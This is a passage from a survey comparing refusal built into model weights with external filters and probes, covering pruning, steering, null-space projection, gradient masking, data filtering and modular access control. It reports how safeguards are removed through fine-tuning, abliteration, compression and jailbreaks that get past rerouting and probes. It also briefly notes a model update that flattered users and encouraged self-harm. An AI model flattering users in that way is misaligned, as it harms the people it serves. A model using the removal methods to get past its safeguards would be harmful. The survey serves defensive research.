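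They conclude that separability depends on the ability, and that B-TAP doesn't produce it wherever it is used. That seems right, but the test exaggerates the contrast. An answer counts as very harmful only if it is specific, which requires facts, while answering trivia requires no skill at writing harmful text. A fairer test would measure how pruning facts affects grammar or arithmetic.

### Steering a single refusal feature

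O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, found damage to capabilities much less related to refusal. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the activations after the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens while the model refused one typical harmful request. The researchers tested features from this group, chose the one that raised refusals most reliably, and held it at a fixed high value on every prompt.

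They compared this with a safety prompt and with attention steering, which makes some of the model's attention heads concentrate on the safety prompt.

| Setting | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Attention steering | 91.6% | 56.4% | 56.3% | 69.1% |
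| Feature held at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

MMLU questions have four options, so a score of 36% is only 11 points better than guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so over-refusal doesn't explain the fall. The steered model got more questions wrong, in mathematics as well as in subjects that might sound dangerous, and it chose option C far more often than the other options.

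O'Brien and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a feature that makes the model talk about Western philosophy. The benchmark losses were at least as large, and the model once claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. They raise the possibility that refusal features are deeply entangled with general abilities. The philosophy result suggests instead that holding almost any feature at an unusual value on every prompt disturbs the model. A test on Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar trade-off. Refusals of harmful prompts rose from 59.8% to 80.0%, and the GSM8K score fell from 78.9% to 60.7%.

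### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) searched five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters for a linear subspace, or set of directions in the weights, used only for safety. They didn't find one. If there were one, a developer could edit those directions and leave everything else alone.

Researchers subtracted a base model's weights from those of its chat version to get the change that alignment training made. They then ranked the directions in each weight matrix by how much of that change lay along them. They trained the chat model further on either mathematics or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new change that lay along the top-ranked directions. If those directions were specific to safety, they should matter much more for the harmful training than for the mathematics.

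In the smallest Qwen model, full training on mathematics raised accuracy from 0.47 to 0.61, and full training on harmful answers raised harmfulness from 1.55 to 2.09 on a five-point scale. Keeping only the top quarter of the directions preserved about 43% of the gain in mathematics and 46% of the rise in harmfulness. A random quarter preserved about 20% of each. The top directions therefore preserved more of the effect of training than random ones did, but by about the same amount for mathematics and harmfulness.

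Ponkshe and colleagues also tried the reverse, training models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples and then removing the part of the weight change that lay along the alignment directions. Mathematical ability and harmfulness fell together. The weight changes from harmful training overlapped more with those from mathematics training than with those from alignment. They found no separate region for harm in the activations either, where two sets of harmful prompts sometimes had less in common with each other than with mathematics problems.

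Ponkshe and colleagues studied directions in weight matrices, while B-TAP picks out individual weights. This may help explain why their results seem to contradict B-TAP, which reduced harmful answers much more than general ability by removing at most about one weight in 100,000. A direction usually combines a great many weights, so such a small number would hardly affect the top-ranked directions or an average overlap between them. B-TAP also discards any candidate weight that harmless answers depend on, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues did not screen their directions this way.

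Model size also affects how well harmful generation can be separated from general ability. B-TAP separated them poorly or not at all in Qwen models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and Ponkshe and colleagues studied only models in that size range. The two papers therefore agree more than their titles suggest.

Steering may still work without a safety subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a direction can control refusal at one layer of one model, but they doubt that any such direction is specific to safety and stays so when the model changes. This is a problem mainly for defences that try to preserve safety during further training by protecting a safety subspace.

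### Preservation examples and penalties

The simplest protection is a preservation set. B-TAP uses one to remove weights from its list. Orgad and colleagues found that 412 harmless examples worked better than 128, but that larger samples gave no meaningful further improvement. Adding different kinds of examples might help, as the financial questions suggest.

Training methods use harmless examples to penalise drift from the original model. Representation rerouting penalises changes in the activations, and fail-closed training penalises changes in the predicted next words. The penalty on activations is stricter, since a model's internal state can change without affecting its output. Both penalties still allow damage, because training will make an update that lowers the safety loss by 1.0 and raises the weighted penalty by 0.4, which reduces the total loss.

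### Null-space projection

*AlphaSteer* uses a constraint instead of a penalty. It doesn't add one fixed vector to every activation, as ordinary steering does, but computes the vector from the activation itself:

h′ = h + λΔh

Here Δ is a matrix and λ sets the strength. The aim is for Δh to be zero on harmless prompts and equal to a refusal direction r on harmful ones. The method achieves this by making Δ respond only to the null space of the harmless activations, meaning the directions along which none of them has any component. The procedure for one layer is:

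1. Record the activation at the last token of many harmless prompts, and put these vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix H_b.
2. Compute H_bH_bᵀ and find its eigenvectors. The eigenvalue of each one is the sum of the squared components of the harmless activations along it.
3. Keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalue is zero, and call the matrix of these Û. The projection P = ÛÛᵀ removes everything outside the null space.
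4. Record the activations H_m for harmful prompts. Find the matrix Δ̃ that makes Δ̃PH_m as close as possible to R, which is r repeated once per prompt, while keeping Δ̃P small. A formula gives the answer directly, so this step needs no gradual training.
5. Set Δ = Δ̃P.

A two-dimensional example shows why this works. The three harmless activations are (2, 0), (−1, 0) and (3, 0). Their squared components add up to 14 along the first axis and 0 along the second, so the null space is the second axis, and P turns any (x, y) into (0, y). The harmful activation is (1, 2) and the refusal direction is (4, 2). P turns the harmful activation into (0, 2), and the matrix that takes any (x, y) to (2y, y) turns that into (4, 2). With λ = 1, the harmful activation becomes (1, 2) + (4, 2) = (5, 4). P turns the harmless activation (3, 0) into (0, 0), so nothing is added to it and it stays the same.

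The refusal direction here has a large component along the axis that harmless prompts use. This does no harm because the constraint limits which inputs trigger the push, regardless of its direction.

The protection fails when harmless and harmful prompts share directions. A new harmless prompt at (3, 1), perhaps a question about storing pesticides safely, would get (2, 1), which is half the full push towards refusal. Adding such prompts to the harmless set can leave the edit with no effect. With (1, 1) included, the eigenvalues become about 15.07 and 0.93. Neither is zero, so the null space contains only the zero vector.

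Real activations are likely to have the same problem once the harmless set is large and varied. AlphaSteer therefore treats a chosen share of the smallest eigenvalues as zero. In the example, it would use the direction with eigenvalue 0.93, which is roughly (−0.07, 1.00). The harmful activation (1, 2) has a component of 1.92 along this direction, and the harmless activation (1, 1) has a component of 0.93. If the harmful prompt gets the full push, the harmless one gets 0.93 / 1.92 ≈ 48% of it. The guarantee is exact only for a true null space and only for the prompts in the sample.

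The published results are good. The developers measured the share of attacks stopped across seven kinds of jailbreak, and averaged the scores from four tests of usefulness (harmless questions that sound alarming, general instructions and two sets of mathematics problems).

| Model | Attacks stopped: original, plain steering, AlphaSteer | Usefulness: original, plain steering, AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|
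| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0%, 100%, 91.9% | 67.1, 29.1, 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6%, 100%, 97.3% | 77.6, 19.7, 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7%, 99.4%, 98.2% | 63.8, 2.4, 62.4 |

On the alarming-sounding questions, Llama's compliance fell from 92.4% to 91.2% with AlphaSteer and to 4.0% with plain steering. Both methods use the same refusal direction, so the difference comes from AlphaSteer's matrix. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, which introduces a rival method, reports that its own implementation of AlphaSteer, run at different strengths, had a worse trade-off than the rival method on all three models tested, especially Qwen2.5-7B. Neither group is neutral, since each was evaluating its own method. AlphaSteer's developers say they don't know how well it works on larger models or on models trained to reason at length.

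AlphaSteer runs as added software, so the refusals it causes are secondary. But the same projection can protect an edit stored in the weights. If a developer changes a weight matrix W to W + ΔP, an input x with Px = 0 still produces Wx. AlphaEdit, an earlier method for correcting facts in language models, already restricts weight changes this way, as Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*.

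Their own method, NullSteer, applies the projection to models that read images as well as text. On MiniGPT-4, the most severe image-based attacks succeeded 7.3% of the time against NullSteer, 9.1% against the best earlier steering method, and 37.3% against a defence that turns suspicious images into text. Zhu and colleagues report that performance on general benchmarks stayed close to the original. They also add a term meant to suppress directions linked to jailbreaks, but the formula as printed rewards changes along those directions, so either the sign or the description is probably wrong.

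### Removing false refusals

A developer can also try to repair over-refusal after training. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, did this for ordinary chat models, which often refuse harmless questions that sound alarming. They computed a false-refusal vector w by applying difference-in-means to 128 such questions that triggered refusals and 128 plainly harmless ones. They derived a true-refusal vector v from harmful questions in the same way.

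The two vectors overlap, so removing w from the activations weakens both kinds of refusal. In Llama-2-7B, this raised compliance with alarming-sounding harmless questions from 14.8% to 100%, but it also raised compliance with harmful ones from 2.3% to 46.1%. Wang and colleagues therefore first subtract the shared part:

w′ = w − λ(v · w)v

Here v has length 1. If v = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8), then v · w = 0.6, and with λ = 1 the corrected vector is (0, 0.8). Removing the corrected vector's direction from an activation leaves its component along v unchanged. In Llama-2-7B, compliance with the harmless questions then rose to 65.6%, while compliance with harmful ones was 3.1%. In the paper's main results, compliance with harmful questions is 5.4%, so the repair may slightly reduce safety.

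The edit also worked on larger models, though less completely. Llama-2-70B answered 30.5% of the alarming-sounding questions after the edit, up from 4.7%. MMLU scores changed by less than a point in all five models. Because the edit only removes a direction, a developer can store it in the weights, so the model needs no extra computation when it runs.

A smaller λ leaves more of the shared part in w′, so removing w′ makes the model more permissive. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a cook who asks how to cut the heads off some fish. At λ = 1 the model refuses, giving respect for the fish as one reason. At 0.8 it warns that cutting off the heads can harm the fish's health. At 0.6 it explains how to cut them off.

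The same correction might undo some of the over-refusal that steering or pruning causes, but Wang and colleagues tested it only on models without those edits. Their safety tests also used direct harmful questions, so the results don't show whether the corrected models are easier to jailbreak.

### Preparing the separation during training

All of these protections work with whatever arrangement of weights ordinary training produced. A developer who trains a model from scratch can instead choose where it stores certain knowledge. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a general way to do this, which multiplies the gradients from each training example by a mask that depends on the example. The mask's values are usually 1, which lets a change through, or 0, which blocks it. If all the biology texts can change only one region of the network, much of the model's knowledge of biology should end up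 there, and the developer can delete that region later.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They reserve some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the knowledge they may want to remove. A classifier then sorts the training texts into three groups:

- On texts that clearly concern the target subject, the model runs normally, but only the reserved weights change.
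- On texts that clearly don't, the reserved weights count as zero, so the model learns to manage without them.
- On texts the classifier is unsure about, training proceeds as usual and any weight can change.

If a biology article produces gradients of 0.3 for an ordinary weight and −0.2 for a reserved one, a training step of size 0.1 would normally change them by −0.03 and +0.02. A mask blocks the first change, so the article updates only the reserved weight. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

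The main advantage of gradient masking is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. If a data filter misses a biology article, the whole model learns from it. With gradient masking, the reserved weights already handle biology, so an unlabelled biology article mostly changes those weights even though nothing restricts the update to them. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer. Whenever some of the Spanish was unlabelled, masking removed Spanish more thoroughly than filtering did, but it also left the model somewhat worse at English.

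A more realistic test used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. The comparison was with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter dropped only biology articles, and the strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general knowledge, the masked model knew less biology than either filtered model, but masking slowed its learning of everything else by 6%.

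The removal was also fairly hard to reverse. The masked model needed further training on 92 million tokens of biology to match an ordinary model. A strictly filtered model needed the same amount, a weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and a model that had unlearned biology through RMU needed only 13 million.

These models are tiny by current standards. The evidence that masking improves with size is that less Spanish leaked into the ordinary weights as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. The developer also has to choose the subject before training begins. Most importantly, masking doesn't separate the harmful uses of knowledge from the legitimate ones. The experiment removed all of biology, including what a student or a nurse would want.

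A narrower target needs a classifier that can distinguish dangerous biology from the rest, which is difficult. Shilov and colleagues cite one that caught 98% of hazardous texts with 44% precision, meaning that 56% of the texts it flagged were harmless. Filtering with it discarded over 8% of the training data. Masking would let the model train on those texts, but much of what it learned from them would be lost when the reserved weights were removed.

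### Measuring the damage

Any method can look harmless if it hardly changes the model. In AlphaSteer's tests on Qwen2.5-7B, one earlier steering method stopped 47% of attacks and left the model with a usefulness score of 63.9, while another stopped 80% and left it with 53.5. These figures don't show which method is better, because the first might do more damage than the second at a strength that also stopped 80% of attacks.

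A fair comparison holds the refusal rate on harmful prompts constant. In the experiments on Phi-3 Mini, attention steering refused 91.6% of harmful prompts, and the refusal feature held at 10 refused 90.7%. At these similar rates, the feature caused fewer refusals of harmless prompts (40.6% against 56.4%) and a slightly smaller loss on MMLU. The safety prompt did much less damage than either, but it raised refusals of harmful prompts only to 69.5%, so how much damage it would do at 90% is unknown. Researchers usually handle this by running each method at several strengths and plotting usefulness against refusal. The AlphaSteer paper did this and found that the other steering methods preserved usefulness only at low strengths.

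Broad benchmarks are also poor at detecting damage confined to a few subjects. If MMLU's 57 subjects all counted equally and a model fell from 68% to guessing (25%) in one of them, its average would drop by 43 / 57 ≈ 0.75 points, which most readers would dismiss as noise. Damage is most likely in the harmless subjects closest to the target, so an edit against malware should be tested on ordinary programming and computer security, and an edit against chemical weapons on school chemistry. The pruned Llama lost only five points on a set of general reasoning tests, but it stopped answering most questions about personal finance.

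Testers also have to read the answers. A program that counts stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" could classify about three-quarters of the pruned Qwen2.5-14B's responses to financial questions as refusals, even though the model gave long answers to 93% of the questions. Counting refusals would also have missed the errors in Phi-3 Mini's benchmark answers, where the steered model never refused but got most of the mathematics wrong.

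## How built-in refusal and added filters compare

Even if editing the weights does no damage, it is worth doing only if it stops something that a filter would let through. That depends mainly on how much access a user has to the model. Most people can only send prompts to a company's service. Some customers can also fine-tune through that service, paying the company to train a private copy of the model on their own examples. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computer and change it.

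| What the other party can do | Filters and monitors | Refusal in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Send prompts | Stay in place | Stays in place |
| Fine-tune through the service | Stay in place, though probes may need retraining | Can wear off, even by accident |
| Hold the weights | Absent if the user leaves them out | Lasts until someone trains or edits it away |

### Sending prompts: probes and rerouting

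Built-in refusal and added filters both work against someone who can only send prompts, so the useful comparison is how much each one stops. One such comparison came out of a public disagreement about representation rerouting. Fabien Roger, who co-developed contrastive weight arithmetic, doubted that rerouting would beat a well-made probe, and gave 70% odds that a probe trained and tested on the same data would match or beat it. Zou and colleagues then added probes to their paper and released their code, which Roger spent a day experimenting with.

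The prediction was wrong. The probe did much better than the older defences in the paper, but significantly worse than rerouting. The attackers had targeted only the model's output, not the probe, which if anything favoured the probe.

Roger had also expected one variant of an attack to work much better against rerouting than the standard form. On 50 prompts, the variant succeeded 56% of the time and the standard form 50%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Both rates were higher than those in the paper because Roger relied on an automatic judge, while Zou and colleagues also checked the answers by hand.

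Roger still doubted that rerouting has any special advantage, because Zou and colleagues had better training data than earlier researchers and had worked hard on rerouting's settings. Roger expected probes to perform as well with equal effort, and in that case preferred classifiers, considering them cleaner and easier to control. That may be right, but a quick attempt at a more elaborate classifier did worse than the simple probe. Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI have since put much more effort into building probes, but they compared them with other filters, not with rerouting.

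Roger also found that the rerouted Llama model usually refused harmful requests directly and rarely broke off partway through an answer. So for most prompts it behaved much like a good prompt classifier. It had some odd limits, though, such as declining to write a persuasive article for a military draft in the United States but not one against it. Roger tried only about a dozen prompts of this kind.

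### Fine-tuning through a company's service

A company that offers fine-tuning runs the training and hosts the resulting model, so it can check the customer's examples beforehand and keep its filters around the new model. Checking the examples is the weaker safeguard, since Casper and colleagues list detecting disguised harmful training data as an open problem. Trained refusal is also weak here. Researchers have removed it from a commercial model through such a service for a few dollars, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point.

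Customers can also weaken built-in protection without meaning to when they train a model further. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used rerouting to suppress a model's knowledge of hazardous biology. Further training on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological hazards quickly undid the suppression.

A classifier that reads text is a separate program, so the customer's training can't change it. The training could affect a probe, though, because a probe reads the activations of the changed model. The company would have to retest the probe on every customer's copy or rely on classifiers that read text.

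### How much refusal survives when someone holds the weights

Without filters, a model has only its built-in protection. Casper and colleagues conclude that, in tests by outside researchers, even defences designed to resist tampering have withstood only several hundred steps of hostile training. The defences' developers often report resistance to thousands of examples. These figures are closer than they look, since one step usually covers several examples, but neither amount of training would delay a determined person for long.

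Pruning is not permanent either. Orgad and colleagues found that brief further training on harmful examples largely restored harmful answers in the models they had pruned with B-TAP. However, some of the restored answers looked like harmful answers but lacked the substance. When asked to design a tool for writing fake business reviews, an unpruned Llama model given the same training wrote a full specification, while the pruned one gave only a name and a one-sentence description. When asked for a poem praising a genocide, the pruned model condemned the genocide.

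StrongREJECT, the automatic classifier, gave the two fake-review answers similar scores, 0.95 and 0.81, despite the difference between them. Orgad and colleagues therefore had another language model rate how useful each answer would be to a malicious user, on a scale from 1 to 10. The median rating for the unpruned models was 9, while the pruned models had many more answers rated 4 or lower. So pruning left some protection after this training, but longer training might well remove it.

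The way a model learned to refuse also affects how easily its refusals can be removed. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025), refusal was easiest to remove from small models that had little safety training beyond examples of refusing. It partly survived in models trained on several kinds of curated data. Qwen-3, an ordinary chat model, also kept its refusals, so curated data can't be the whole explanation. The test used only 50 harmful prompts per model.

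### A model that never learned the hazard

O'Brien and colleagues wanted protection that further training couldn't quickly undo, so they kept hazardous biology out of the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A program searched every document for terms typical of hazardous biology. The stricter filter removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the main training data. The milder filter used a small classifier to recheck some of those documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

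The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone and also used a version that presents each option separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their general knowledge stayed about the same, though the stricter filter slightly lowered MMLU scores.

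The filtered models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology papers, over ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. Their scores rose but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's. Training on Wikipedia text, which had undone rerouting, made no difference.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. It amounts to less than a thousandth of the text used in the original training. They suspect that an attacker's main obstacle would be obtaining good training data, since producing the research datasets and tests for this field cost more than $200,000. It is unclear how much this would protect against a well-funded group.

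The main weakness is that a model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested the models on them with and without the summary. The filtered models scored close to chance without the summary and close to the unfiltered model with it. A model with a search tool could find such text by itself.

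This matters less if the user could have found and understood the same documents alone. But Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search for technical answers better than novices do. If the same is true of models, a model that lacks knowledge of a subject would also be worse at searching for information about it. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

Filtering training data also seems to work only for some kinds of harm. Other researchers filtered out toxic text, and their models were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns technical facts from a few documents, but can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime, which need no precise knowledge, from almost any text. A developer can therefore use filtering to keep a virology method out of a model, but still has to train the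 model not to write hate speech.

The details of the filter probably matter a great deal. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. The Deep Ignorance models were fairly weak, and their developers never turned them into chatbots, so the results may not apply exactly to a modern assistant.

### What compression does to refusal

People who download a model often compress it to fit on their own hardware. Quantization stores each weight with less precision, and distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Casper and colleagues list quantization, distillation and pruning among the changes known to impair safety. A user who only wants a faster model may therefore weaken its refusals without noticing.

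Stored edits could be especially sensitive to rounding because many of them are small. In the earlier C-ΔΘ example, the edit changed a weight from 0.50 to 0.58. If quantization rounds every weight to the nearest 0.25, both values become 0.50 and the edit to that weight is lost. Real formats usually have finer steps, and an edit changes many weights at once, so some of the effect would probably survive. B-TAP's zeros would normally stay at zero, but the weights around them would shift. Casper and colleagues write that researchers have not yet done adversarial studies that combine these changes with tamper-resistant training. A developer who relies on built-in refusal should therefore test the compressed versions that people will run.

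### The spread of models with refusal removed

Models with refusal removed are now easy to find. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, listed more than 6,000 models with refusal removed by one common method, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a figure of over 6,500 for July, but it covers several labels, so the two 2026 counts don't show how fast the number is growing. They also don't show how many people use the models, and many entries are probably versions of the same few originals. Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many others in place, which raises doubts about how it applies its content policy.

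In a CTC Sentinel article, Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism reported tests of 27 models on requests for help with terrorism. Two were publicly available versions with refusal removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Ordinary models also failed to refuse some requests. Across the whole test, only 57% of responses were full refusals, and another 15% gave an answer after a warning about the danger.

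Hadley considers open weights valuable for privacy, cost and national independence, and he doesn't want to stop their release. He wants developers to try removing their own models' refusals before release and publish the results, and he knows of no major open-weight release for which this was done. Casper and colleagues name one partial exception. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of it to behave badly and reported the results. That test measured how dangerous an altered model could become, not how hard the refusals are to remove.

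Models that never refuse also have legitimate uses. Michigan Public mentions cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. It also interviewed Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals. He objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable, and argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. His objection applies to both built-in refusal and filters, and better engineering doesn't resolve it.

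### Cost and speed of correction

A filter adds computation to every request, though only a little in Anthropic's newest design. Built-in refusal takes computation before release, and the amount varies greatly by method. Rerouting needs only a short training run, while filtering the training data requires training a new model.

Filters are usually quicker to correct after a new failure. The developer can retrain a small classifier without changing the main model, so there is no need to check whether the model has become worse at tasks such as mathematics. Editing the main model's weights may be just as quick, but the developer then has to repeat those checks.

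A company that hosts its own model can also go back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues describe how OpenAI did this in April 2025, after outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Nobody can do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could publish a better version, but the existing copies would keep working.

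### Access for vetted specialists

A vaccine researcher may need answers that a company would refuse to give a stranger. If the company uses filters, it can fairly easily relax them for that researcher's account. Most built-in refusal is the same for everyone, and a model that never learned virology can't help the researcher.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could use the weakness of filtered models to its advantage by giving the model access to a restricted library when a trusted user is using it. The knowledge would then be in the library, which the company controls, rather than in the weights.

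Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built the switch into the network. Their method, GRAM, extends the idea behind selective gradient masking. It adds a small module to every layer for each sensitive subject, and the company turns the modules on or off:

output = core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …

Each m is 1 if the user is allowed access to that subject and 0 if not. In the main experiment, training on a virology paper always updated the virology module but updated the rest of the network, the core, only about half of the time. This limited how much virology the core learned. On one in five ordinary batches, a randomly chosen module was also active, so that the core learned to work with or without a module.

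Roland and colleagues measure what a model has lost by how much training an ordinary model would need to predict the same text equally well. In a small test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.99 on a topic whose module was on. It scored 0.61 on a topic whose module was off, which means it predicted those stories as well as an ordinary model that had done 61% of its training. A model that had never trained on the topic scored 0.65, so by this measure GRAM predicted the stories about as well as if it had never trained on the topic either. Both scores are this high because much of what helps to predict a story is ordinary English.

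A larger test used a model with 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The model matched models trained on filtered data, with one training run instead of five. After limited further training, it regained the removed subjects about as slowly as they did. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, data filtering and GRAM both removed the chosen subjects more thoroughly, which is encouraging because much of the other evidence on data filtering comes from small models.

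The company still has to decide who gets which module, so part of the protection remains outside the weights. A company that published the weights would have to leave out the sensitive modules, since any user could switch them on.

### Auditing and over-refusal

A filter leaves a record of what it blocked and when. The company can run it on past traffic, count its mistakes, and try a new threshold before the change affects anyone. The effects of an edit to the model's weights are harder to measure, because they can appear in any answer, including answers to questions no tester thought to ask.

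By contrast, outsiders such as a government that wants independent evidence may find built-in refusal easier to check than filters, if the model's weights are available. Researchers can examine an open-weight model as closely as they like, but they can test a company's filters only through its service or with its permission.

Over-refusal is easier to adjust in a filter. If chemists complain, the company can raise the threshold for chemistry the same day and lower it again if attacks increase. Adjusting built-in refusal takes a new edit or more training, which may also change how the refusals are worded. However, filters don't necessarily refuse fewer harmless requests than built-in refusal does. HARC, for example, made two models refuse fewer harmless prompts than before while resisting more attacks. People with open weights can also fix over-refusal themselves, which is one innocent reason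 to alter a model.

### Where to put the effort

People who want to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model point to the failures of safeguards added later. *Deep Ignorance*, an article by EleutherAI, which led the filtering work, argues that a model which doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help with one, even if it never refuses. It criticises other developers for fitting open-weight models with safeguards designed for hosted services, because users can remove them, even by accident. The argument is weaker for the many kinds of misuse that need no secret facts. A scam message requires good prose, and a cyberattack may need the same programming skills as fixing software.

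The main argument for filters is that a company can see what they do, change them quickly, and apply different rules to different customers. Attackers keep finding new methods, so the ability to respond may matter more than a defence that looks slightly stronger on the day of release. Roger prefers classifiers when performance is equal, which fits this view. But these advantages depend on a company continuing to host the model and maintain the filter, so the argument hardly applies to open-weight models.

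O'Brien and colleagues favour combining layers, because filtered data and rerouting protect against different attacks. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel go further and assume that every technical safeguard will sometimes fail. They want stronger safeguards and better preparation outside the model, such as stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They also propose release standards that become stricter as models become more capable, with some weights available only to verified users. This avoids relying on any single defence, but it requires governments and companies to agree on thresholds that don't exist yet.

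### Whether the layers fail together

Like several refusal directions, combined layers help most if they fail independently. If a filter and a model's own refusal each miss 10% of harmful requests, independent mistakes would let only 1% past both. Now suppose that 5% of harmful requests get past both layers every time, perhaps because of an unusual disguise. To miss 10% overall, each layer must miss about 5.3% of the rest, so the share that gets past both is

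0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3%

The combination still helps, but it lets through five times as many harmful requests as independent layers would. A company can check whether its layers fail independently by running the same attacks with each layer switched off in turn, then with both on.

O'Brien and colleagues came close to such a test with filtered training data and rerouting:

| Challenge | Filtered data | Rerouting | Both |
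|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous information in the prompt | Fails | Resists | Resists |
| Long further training | Partly resists | Fails | Partly resists |
| The two together | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The layers have different weaknesses, so against a single kind of attack, one can still work when the other fails. The combination did better than either layer alone against some attacks on the prompt and on the model's internal states. But someone who has the weights can use more than one kind of attack, and no combination in the study withstood both kinds at once. Someone who can only send prompts can't retrain the model, so these results make a stronger case for combining layers in hosted models than in open ones.

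Filters and built-in refusal can also fail on the same attacks. The few long conversations that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined got past rerouting and misled a classifier that read the model's activations, so a probe trained on single exchanges would probably fail on them too. A separate classifier that reads the whole conversation as text may complement built-in refusal better, which fits Anthropic's finding that its probe and its external classifier tended to make different mistakes. The safety prompt and the edit against sexism worked largely independently, even though safety prompts rely on the same weights as the model's built-in behaviour.

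Layers built in different ways can still miss the same requests if a company trains them all from the same list of harms. In Hadley's test, models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about topics such as operational security (avoiding detection). He concludes that developers had prepared for the questions they expected. If the same expectations shape a company's training data, filter and probe, a request that nobody thought of can get past all three.
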